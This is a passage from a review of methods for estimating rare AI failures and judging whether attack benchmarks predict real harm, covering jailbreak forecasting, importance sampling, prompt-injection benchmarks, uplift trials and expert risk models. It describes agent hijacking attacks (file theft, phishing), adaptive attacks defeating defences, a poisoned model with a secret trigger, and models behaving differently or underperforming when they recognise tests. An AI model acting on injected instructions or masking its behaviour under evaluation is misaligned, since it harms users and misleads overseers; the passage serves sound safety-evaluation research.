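The researchers tested the method on attempts to get instructions for 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They made each forecast from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared it with the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests, *p* was the probability that the model would answer with one particular sentence, which can be calculated in a single run.

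The straight-line method, which fits a line to the highest ten scores, had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. With 1,000 test queries instead of 100, the straight-line method's error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude to 1.3. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must typically have missed by a factor of well over 1,000.

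The straight-line forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the baseline. Jones and colleagues consider 50 per cent ideal, but the benchmark for this method should be 63 per cent. If one query in *n* exceeds a threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* queries exceeds it is again 63 per cent, so even a perfect *Q*(*n*) would be too low that often. The forecasts therefore clearly tend to overestimate the danger, which is usually safer than underestimating it.

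Large errors are unsurprising when the line depends on ten queries. In the invented example, if the *p* for the top 0.1 per cent had been one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have fallen from 1.7 per cent to 0.03 per cent, also a factor of about 50. An organisation can still use such a forecast to judge whether a failure is closer to one in a thousand or one in a billion, but it is too rough for choosing between two products with similar records.

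A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real jailbreaks. Jones and colleagues collected at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries and the probabilities were much larger. When no test query had a *p* above 50 per cent but a later one did, the forecast predicted this 75 per cent of the time.

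The highest *p* isn't the only quantity of interest. If users send *n* different queries once each, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be high even if each query's chance of failure, *p*, is low. In 100,000 queries with a *p* of one in 10,000 each, at least one failure is almost certain. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure, made from 1,000 test queries, had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

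### Borrowing answers from a less safe model

The forecast requires *p* for each test query, and measuring a small *p* by repeated sampling is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing replies from a different distribution, in which the harmful ones are common, and then giving each reply a weight that corrects for the change. If π(*x*) is the probability that the model under test gives reply *x*, *q*(*x*) is the probability under the substitute distribution, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, then

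$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where *k* is the number of replies drawn from *q*.

In an invented example, a model has only two harmful replies to a query. It gives reply A with probability 0.00002 and reply B with probability 0.0001, so the true *p* is 0.00012. The substitute gives A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.1. Each A therefore has a weight of 0.00002/0.3, or about 0.000067, and each B has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. If 100 draws from the substitute produce 28 As and 11 Bs, the estimate is (28 × 0.000067 + 11 × 0.001)/100, or about 0.00013. If the 100 draws came from the model itself, the chance of seeing neither reply would be 99 per cent.

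The estimate is unbiased (correct on average over many repetitions) if the substitute can produce every harmful reply the model can. Even then, a bad substitute can still give misleading results. If it gave reply B only once in 100,000 draws, 999 out of 1,000 tests with 100 draws would contain no B and would estimate *p* at about 0.00002, a sixth of the true value. In the remaining test, B would have a weight of 10 and push the estimate above 10 per cent. The average would be right, but almost every tester would get a figure that was too low, with nothing in the results to show it.

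*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately less safe version of the model under test as the substitute. Because the two versions are related, the less safe one tends to produce the same harmful replies, only more often. To measure directly how rare such replies are, the researchers first sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five safety-trained models without any jailbreak and collected 10,000 replies to each request.

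| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with a harmful reply among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rose from five requests to about 232. The settings may explain some of the rise, because the single reply used the most likely word at every step while the 10,000 replies included random variation. The judge's false positives, which accumulate over repeated attempts, may also explain some of it. The Olmo result suggests that false positives are rare. Even if all of Olmo's flagged replies were mistakes, the judge would have been wrong only about twice in 100,000 replies. Unless the judge does worse on Llama's replies, false positives could not explain most of the 74 per cent.

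Importance sampling matched the brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies. The researchers report that 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 500 would contain no harmful replies 95 per cent of the time.

The comparison left out requests with no harmful reply among the 10,000, so it provides little evidence about much smaller probabilities. The paper still lists estimates as low as 5 in a trillion. Nobody could check that figure by brute force, and a substitute that misses an important type of harmful reply would make the estimate too low. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers of most commercial models cannot use it without the developer's help.

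Estimates that need less computation make it practical to compare many wordings of a request. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to design a jailbreak. Many paraphrases changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst paraphrase. A very low *p* for one wording is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

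Angell and colleagues then used 30 per cent of the paraphrases to predict the worst case among the other 70 per cent. If a share *F* of queries has a *p* at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries has a *p* above it is 1 − *F*^*n*. The predictions were close, but this was an easy test. The split was random, so almost every new query had a reworded version among the queries used for the prediction, and the new set was only a little more than twice as large as that one.

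### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Splitting methods avoid the need for a substitute model. They reach a rare outcome through intermediate stages that are each fairly common. If *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on are rising levels of some measure of progress, *s*, and *L*ₖ is the failure itself, then

$$\Pr(s\ge L_K) = \Pr(s\ge L_1)\times\Pr(s\ge L_2\mid s\ge L_1)\times\cdots\times\Pr(s\ge L_K\mid s\ge L_{K-1})$$

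A one-in-a-million event might consist of six successive stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of occurring once the previous stage has been reached. Testers can estimate each chance from a modest sample, as long as they start each stage's trials from cases that reached the previous stage.

Liu and colleagues' Weighted Ensemble method, published in October 2026, applies a similar idea to replies that the model has only partly written. Suppose the model begins 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and after a few words 98 look harmless and two look as though they might become harmful (these figures are invented). The method copies the two possibly harmful beginnings until there are 50 of them and keeps a random 50 of the others. To compensate, it divides each group's total weight equally among its members, so the 50 possibly harmful beginnings share a weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each, and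 the 50 harmless-looking ones share 0.98.

The model then continues all 100 replies in its usual way. If five of the promising copies turn out harmful and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2 per cent. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 100 replies would contain at least one harmful reply less than a fifth of the time. The method can repeat the sorting and copying several times within a reply.

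The estimate is unbiased however the replies are grouped, but poor grouping makes it less precise. Judging an unfinished reply is difficult because its first words may contain nothing harmful. In the most successful versions, Liu and colleagues grouped early fragments by the model's internal state and later ones by a harm score.

One test of Weighted Ensemble used a small model that writes children's stories and estimated how often it would continue an innocent opening with something toxic. Direct sampling of about a million stories gave a probability of 1.24 in 100,000. The best version of Weighted Ensemble used 14,336 stories per run, and direct sampling would need 2.16 times as many to be as precise. A version that grouped fragments by harm score alone needed more stories than direct sampling for the same precision, and one that grouped them randomly did even worse.

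Applying the same calculation to the spread that Liu and colleagues report for the method of Angell and colleagues gives a gain of about 0.6, so importance sampling was also worse than direct sampling on this task. The original paper reported tenfold to twentyfold savings, but here a rival team ran the method on a different kind of model. The average estimates don't show which method is more accurate, because the reference value is based on only 13 toxic stories. Its 95 per cent interval, about 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000, includes the averages of nearly all the methods.

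On Llama-3.1-8B, Weighted Ensemble's estimates were closer than those of rival methods to the reference probabilities of a harmful reply in all three categories of harm in the main results. But those probabilities ranged from 0.25 to 3.8 per cent. Each method was allowed 1,024 replies, and in two of the three categories, that many ordinary replies would have contained more than 25 harmful ones on average. The results therefore don't show how well the method works on a large model when failures are truly rare.

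Weighted Ensemble's clearest advantage appears when testers change their definition of harm after a run. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as harmful, which raised the true probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. They then recalculated the estimates from the existing stories. The importance sampling estimate was 58 per cent too low, because the substitute had specialised in the most toxic stories, while the best Weighted Ensemble estimates were within 2 per cent of the true value. A company that revises its safety policy could recalculate such results without generating new replies.

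*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a related technique from statistical physics. The researchers start with a complete text, then repeatedly cut it off at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the change. The acceptance rule favours texts with the rare property. The researchers run the process with several strengths of this preference and combine the results. They study harmless properties, such as how often a model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read.

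### Scoring estimates of rare events

A researcher who compares these methods has to decide how bad each mistake is. If the true probability is one in a million, estimates of zero and two in a million are equally far away in absolute terms, but the zero is much more dangerous. Wu and Hilton therefore used a measure that depends on the ratio of the true probability *p* to the estimate *p̂*:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{p}{\hat p} - \log\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

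An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which search methods often return when they don't find a failure. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody has in a real evaluation.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published a replacement in July 2026 that needs no such adjustment:

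$$\text{loss} = \int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The parameter α sets how heavily the loss penalizes an underestimate relative to an equally large overestimate. The two penalties are roughly equal when α is about 1.5, and higher values penalize underestimates more. When averaging over many events, Parulekar and Liu also rescale the losses so that the more common events don't dominate the average.

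The choice of α changed which method ranked first. Parulekar and Liu reran Wu and Hilton's benchmark with a new splitting method that works on the model's internal values. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat the older extrapolation method on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method won because it tended to overestimate. The search methods that ranked first in Wu and Hilton's comparison often returned zero and did poorly without the adjustment.

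Whoever commissions the estimate therefore has to choose a method. A developer deciding whether to release a model that might help someone build a weapon may prefer one that errs on the high side. A team with 50 possible flaws to investigate and time for five needs accurate estimates, because false alarms would use up its time. Both should choose α before seeing the results, since otherwise they can pick the value that favours their preferred method.

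### What the estimates take for granted

All of these methods estimate the probability of failure under some distribution of queries, but real users may send different queries. Suppose a test covers ordinary office email perfectly and finds a failure rate of one in a billion. If one real message in 10,000 is in a language missing from the test, and the assistant fails on 10 per cent of those, the overall failure rate is one in 100,000. A better fit to the office emails would not reveal this. Jones and colleagues tested only changes in the number of queries and left changes in their type to later work. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to include anything that might occur in deployment, but failures would then be even rarer in the test and harder to estimate.

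The forecasts also assume that nobody is looking for the queries that cause failures. An attacker who has found a one-in-a-billion query, or read about it online, can send it on the first try. Jones and colleagues describe their simulated attackers as non-adaptive, so their forecasts are better suited to accidental failures and to crowds of people copying similar attacks than to one determined expert. They also point out that a direct search for failures can turn up ones that would never occur in practice, and can miss common ones by covering the wrong inputs.

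Importance sampling doesn't remove the judge's false positives, which matter most when successes are rare. Using more replies doesn't help, because the method only estimates how often the judge would flag the model's replies. A few hundred human labels cannot detect a false positive rate of one in 100,000. But importance sampling makes the flagged replies easier to check, because it produces many of them and people could start with those that have the largest weights.

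Jones and colleagues avoided using a judge in most of their tests by measuring the probability that a model would produce a particular sentence. This probability can be calculated exactly, but it leaves out answers that give the same information in other words. Counting every answer that contains a keyword captures more of these, but it also counts warnings that mention the keyword.

Finally, the forecast holds only if the tail keeps its shape beyond the range anyone has checked. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment spans six orders of magnitude. The Beta model of repeated attempts makes a similar assumption, but about the hardest goals rather than the queries most likely to succeed.

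The assumption can fail if a model has been poisoned. If an attacker has trained the model to misbehave whenever a query contains a secret phrase, and one query in a million contains it, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing the phrase. If the test misses it, the ten highest scores will all come from ordinary queries and give no information about the phrase's effect, even if they fit a straight line well.

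Rare failures are even harder to estimate for agents because these failures can take many steps. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering. Their formula for longer exchanges multiplies the weights from each turn, but small mismatches between the model and its substitute would also multiply. For an assistant that reads 20 emails before it acts, a few runs could have nearly all the weight.

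Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast after release, using the queries that people send. The developer of the email assistant could track the highest *p* seen each day and investigate if it rose faster than forecast. This would reveal some changes in how people use the product, and every tenfold increase in traffic would let the developer check the shape of the tail a little further out. Tracking would not warn the developer about a secret phrase that nobody had used yet.

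## Do benchmark results predict what real attackers achieve?

A precise test result can still be a poor guide to what real attackers will achieve. Better judges, more trials and forecasts of rare failures all improve the estimate of how a system performs on one kind of test, but a company choosing between two email assistants wants to know which one will lose fewer payroll files to criminals next year.

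*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading machine learning conferences, examines the construct validity of language model benchmarks, meaning how well they measure what they claim to measure. If validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. Psychologists have long checked their own tests in three ways that also suit attack benchmarks:

- Content: the items represent the threat. The 200 goals for the email assistant, and the emails that pursue them, should resemble what attackers want and send.
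- Agreement: the scores agree with other measures of the same thing. Two benchmarks of hidden instructions should rank five email assistants in roughly the same order.
- Prediction: the scores predict outcomes outside the test. Assistants with a low ASR should suffer fewer successful attacks once people use them.

A benchmark can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, two benchmarks built from the same old attacks might agree perfectly but both miss new attacks that criminals invent.

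### Do the items represent the threat?

Researchers often test a new defence on static attacks, which other people wrote before the defence existed. Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Three of the defences add wording to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four use a separate filter, and two rely on information that the attacker isn't supposed to have.

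On AgentDojo, the benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against two of the prompt-based defences, but an automated search that revised its attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. Against one of the trained models, the success rate rose from a reported 2 per cent to 96 per cent. The most resistant of the four filters still failed 71 per cent of the time. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

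Some of the increase would have happened even without adapting to the defence, because the search could try repeatedly at each goal, while a static attack gets one try. Nasr and colleagues also assumed that attackers had ample computing power, and they did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break. A rate of 95 per cent is good evidence that a determined attacker can defeat the defence, but it is not an estimate of how often a stranger with $500 and five messages would do so.

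The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared old and new attacks in a way that depends less on repeated tries. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. CAISI staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace, then tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest old attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

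The testers had set those tasks aside, so the 81 per cent cannot come from fitting the attacks to particular tasks. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the victim's set-up. CAISI doesn't state how many hours the red-teamers spent, so it is hard to judge how many criminals could have done the same. The model is also two years old. But the agent hadn't changed between the two measurements, so the difference came from the attacks.

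Static attacks can still represent attackers who copy what they find online. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful in practice against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

The attack goals in a benchmark also have to represent what real attackers would try to do. CAISI added three kinds of goal that AgentDojo lacked: running a malicious program, stealing large amounts of data, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently carried them out. Across a set of five goals, attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average, and 80 per cent when each attack had 25 attempts. The five included sending a harmless email and stealing the user's largest files for ransom. The theft succeeded much less often than the average but would do far more damage.

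A benchmark with realistic goals can still define success badly. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes checking whether a jailbroken answer is relevant and factually correct, has its steps in the right order, and could work. Like the jailbreak tax, this check measures more than whether the model refused, but it suits instructions with several steps, where one misplaced step can make the whole answer useless.

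Capability benchmarks also leave out parts of real attacks. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) notes that question-and-answer tests of security knowledge often miss the changing conditions of real attack and defence. Tests that require hacking are closer to the threat, but their challenges always have a solution, so they hardly test whether a model can decide which flaws are worth exploiting. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 96.3 per cent of one set of hacking challenges, up from 88.2 per cent for an earlier model, but according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, it still struggled with that decision.

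### Do different measures agree?

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared two ways of attacking 15 commercial models. In single-turn attacks, the attacker sends one message and gets one reply. In multi-turn attacks, the attacker can rephrase a refused request, adopt a persona or escalate gradually. Each model faced 2,006 single-turn prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks. The results for six of the models were:

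| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was about 12 times as vulnerable as GPT-5.4 to single-turn attacks, but GPT-5.4 was about three times as vulnerable as Nova 2 Lite to multi-turn attacks. For eight of the 15 models, the single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. The multi-turn rate was higher for five of them and lower for three. Across those eight and the two Claude Opus models, the rank correlation between the two rates is about 0.47, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The other five models had smaller gaps, so the correlation for all 15 is probably higher.

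Chance cannot explain gaps this large. The multi-turn attacks came from about 97 conversations per model. Even if all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together, GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate would have a margin of error of about nine points, but its gap is 22 points.

But the two tests used different prompts, so the gaps don't measure how much extra messages help an attacker. Nova Micro's success rate fell from 64.9 per cent in the single-turn test to 30.9 per cent in the multi-turn test. With the same goals and opening messages, extra turns couldn't have caused this drop, because an attacker who may send several messages can always start with the single message that works best. The drop must come mostly from other differences, such as harder goals, weaker openings or another way of counting attempts. Conley and Chang selected some of the prompts because they had high success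 rates, and they warn that their results don't estimate how common such attacks are in the real world.

Both researchers work for Cisco, which sells security products. They conclude, in a passage quoted by SC Media, that protection has to move outside the model to measures such as guardrails and monitoring, and Cisco benefits if customers agree. In an earlier Cisco study of eight open models, multi-turn success rates were two to ten times as high as single-turn ones, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The newer study at least didn't simply repeat that pattern, since the rates fell for the three Nova models.

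The study's comparison of Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning is cleaner because the attacks stayed the same. Turning on reasoning lowered the model's multi-turn attack success rate from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent. A benchmark score therefore may not apply to a product that runs the same model with a different setting.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited four benchmarks for agents on up to 22 model versions and found that they, too, ranked the models differently. On R-Judge, where a model judges whether an agent's recorded behaviour was safe, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of the models.

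Agreement between two measures is also hard to interpret when both depend on a third factor. Conley and Chang cite research by Ren and colleagues finding that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed general capability. Two such benchmarks could agree because capable models score well on both. *Safety, or Just Capability?* therefore adjusted for scores on two general knowledge tests. After the adjustment, resistance to jailbreaks had a correlation of 0.72 with results on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. The interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97, so the true agreement could be weak or almost perfect. The two measures also overlap in content, which would produce some agreement even if neither predicted real attacks.

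Finally, when a benchmark becomes too easy, models' scores hardly differ, so they can't be used to test whether higher scores correspond to more successful real attacks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that models are reaching the ceiling within months on tests meant to stay difficult for years. Scores differ again on harder benchmarks, but each new benchmark needs its own evidence that its scores predict what real attackers achieve.

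### Do scores predict outcomes outside the test?

Language models have outperformed experts on several written tests of biology, including ones about planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this ability helps beginners in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that developers add to block dangerous requests.

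The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

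Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of beginners would finish with AI and 12 per cent without it. If the true rate with AI had been 27 per cent, the chance that four or fewer of 77 people would finish was about one in a million. High scores on written tests were therefore a poor predictor of how many beginners would finish.

The trial leaves the size of the uplift much less certain. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Since the rate without AI was 6.6 per cent, that interval corresponds to a rate with AI of 1.6 to 17 per cent. The forecasters' figures imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval, so they could still be right that AI roughly doubles the chance of success, even though they greatly overestimated how many people with AI would finish. So few people finished that the trial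 had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than the internet group completed the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated an uplift of 1.42 times for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They planned this analysis only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

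The researchers offer two explanations for the gap between the benchmark and laboratory results. The first is that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may miss a wrong answer. In one task, the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. The second is that participants may have used the models badly, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. But people who used AI more were not noticeably more successful at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do a procedure teaches a beginner things that a text answer cannot.

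The trial shouldn't reassure anyone about later models, because the newest ones participants could use came out in August 2025, near the end of the eight-week trial. The study also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. And because every participant in the AI group had access to the same models, the trial cannot show how much uplift rises with benchmark scores.

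### Why hacking scores may not predict cybercrime

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), who work at Cisco, divide the assessment of hacking risk into three steps: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it occurs and estimating its consequences. A capability benchmark identifies a hazard and helps with part of the second step by showing how reliably a model performs the task. It doesn't show how much damage criminals would do with the model or whether they will adopt it. Adoption depends on whether the model saves them money, lets them reach more victims, reduces the skill they need or helps them avoid detection.

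Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Several studies had found that language models could write effective phishing emails, and ChatGPT became available in November 2022. Yet the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center found no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain name service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email probably isn't what limits phishing. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a benchmark of persuasive writing measures the wrong skill for those scams.

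The phishing figures are weak evidence. Complaint totals leave out victims who never realised what had happened, and a stable number of attacks could still cause larger losses if each one worked better. Attackers may also have been slow to adopt AI. Figures from 2023 are of little use for judging current agents, which can carry out long sequences of hacking steps without help. But the argument that benchmarks don't measure adoption or damage doesn't depend on those figures.

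Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied their approach to chatbots that answer hackers' technical questions. The models they tested were usually willing to answer realistic questions but were only moderately accurate. The researchers judged the risk moderate, partly because such help gives attackers only a limited advantage. That judgement may not hold for stronger models, so anyone who reuses the approach would have to repeat the test and the reasoning about attackers.

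In their 2026 assessment, the National Academies are more worried about what AI will do for attackers, but they also conclude that AI's cyber capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to measure them. The project started from the premise that reliable cybersecurity metrics were lacking, and its brief included the question of which metrics could track changes in the balance between attackers and defenders. The National Academies compare the situation to the early internet, when developers could easily demonstrate what a system did but struggled to quantify its security. The assessment is expert judgement, in a format that excludes formal findings and recommendations, and it did not test whether any benchmark predicts attacks.

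The two assessments can both be true, because a benchmark can overstate the danger of a skill criminals don't need while another capability that nobody has measured well makes attacks easier.

### Leaked items and recognised tests

If a model trained on a benchmark's items, its score may not predict how it handles new ones. Conley and Chang cite a survey of 210 AI safety benchmarks that lists this contamination among the benchmarks' technical failures. Training on leaked attacks can make a model better at resisting those attacks, so it looks safer than it is, while training on the solutions to leaked hacking tasks makes a model look too dangerous.

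In a hypothetical example, half of a benchmark's attacks have leaked. The leaked attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time and the others 15 per cent, so the overall ASR is 8 per cent. An attacker with fresh attacks of the same quality would succeed 15 per cent of the time, almost twice the benchmark's ASR.

Testers can look for leakage by comparing results on the old items with results on new ones of equal difficulty. CAISI's new attacks were deliberately stronger, so the jump from 11 to 81 per cent is not evidence that the old ones had leaked. A defence can also be fitted too closely to known attacks without a leak, because its developers used those attacks openly. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with almost no failures on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

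A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. An inbox full of obviously invented names, for example, could reveal that an email isn't real. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has recommended that NIST support work on methods to address it in agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant recognises 80 per cent of test cases and resists every attack in them, but attacks succeed in 10 per cent of the others. Its measured attack success rate (ASR) is 2 per cent. If nothing in real email looked like a test, its ASR in use would be 10 per cent.

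Testers could check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by placing the same attacks in artificial and real records and comparing the success rates. Real records, such as the 85 that Gray Swan used for the Beam report, should contain fewer signs of a test, though an inserted attack may still look out of place. In a capability benchmark, a model that performed below its ability when it recognised a test would appear less dangerous than it is.

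### What data would settle the matter

The most direct evidence would be the number of attacks that deployed systems face and the share that succeed. Incident reports provide neither. The companies that run email assistants could estimate both from their logs, with suitable protection for users' privacy. They would have to include messages that no filter had flagged, since any attacks that fooled the filter would be among them.

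A simple random sample would be inefficient. If one message in 100,000 contained an attack (an invented figure), reviewers would have to read a million messages to find about ten attacks. They could sample suspicious messages more heavily and weight the results to correct for the oversampling, as importance sampling does for rare replies. They would also need to check what the assistant did after reading each attack.

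Researchers could then compare how often attacks succeed against each product in use with its benchmark score. They would need many products, because with only 15 and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent interval would run from about zero to 0.8. Products that hold valuable data may also attract more skilled attackers, which would complicate the comparison. To remove that difference, testers could get permission to send the same harmless injections to randomly chosen accounts on every product, much as companies send their own staff mock phishing emails. This would test whether benchmark scores predict attack success on real accounts, but researchers would still need the logs to learn what criminals send.

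To test whether benchmark scores predict uplift, researchers could run a series of randomised trials using models with different scores. Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent with 80 per cent power would take about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Easier tasks or a measure of partial progress would reduce that number. Cybercrime is harder to study this way, because investigators often cannot tell whether an intruder used AI, and failed intrusions leave fewer records. If investigators recorded evidence of AI use in the same way for every intrusion, including failed ones, researchers could check whether the numbers changed after stronger models became available.

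Whichever data they use, benchmark builders should publish their predictions before the results are known. A capability score that rises every year will correlate with almost any kind of crime that is also rising, whether or not AI contributes to the increase.

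## How far can estimates of expected harm be trusted?

Researchers usually estimate expected annual harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Attack tests and benchmarks mainly provide evidence about the chance of success. Estimates of the other three factors depend largely on expert judgement.

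Errors in these inputs multiply too. If each of the four could be about three times too high or too low, and the errors were unrelated, the result could be about nine times too high or too low. If all four were too high, or all four too low, the result could be off by a factor of 81. An expert who imagines a more capable AI system than the one being assessed could easily overestimate all four.

### Nine experts and a language model

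The research organisation SaferAI built nine models of this kind for AI-assisted cybercrime and espionage. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked human experts to estimate the effect of AI in one of the nine scenarios, where an experienced criminal group holds small companies to ransom. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. The scenario had ten inputs, each with five levels of AI ability, defined by the hardest task a system could solve on Cybench or BountyBench. The experts made their estimates, discussed them as a group and then estimated again.

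They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. If an attack step already works 60 per cent of the time, AI can raise that by a factor of 1.7 at most, but the number of attackers has no such limit. Their estimates of quantities also varied more as the benchmark task got harder, and an AI's success at a difficult hacking puzzle is weak evidence of how many people will take up crime.

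The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as people who know they are outliers arguably should. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were far from the average without being noticeably less sure. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI and seems to have overlooked that baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability on one input. With only nine experts, one such answer can shift the average considerably.

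For the other eight scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers prompted to play five cybersecurity experts. When they tested this method on the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. If the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage were all 70 per cent too low, the estimate of total risk would be too low by a factor of 37. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the model did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

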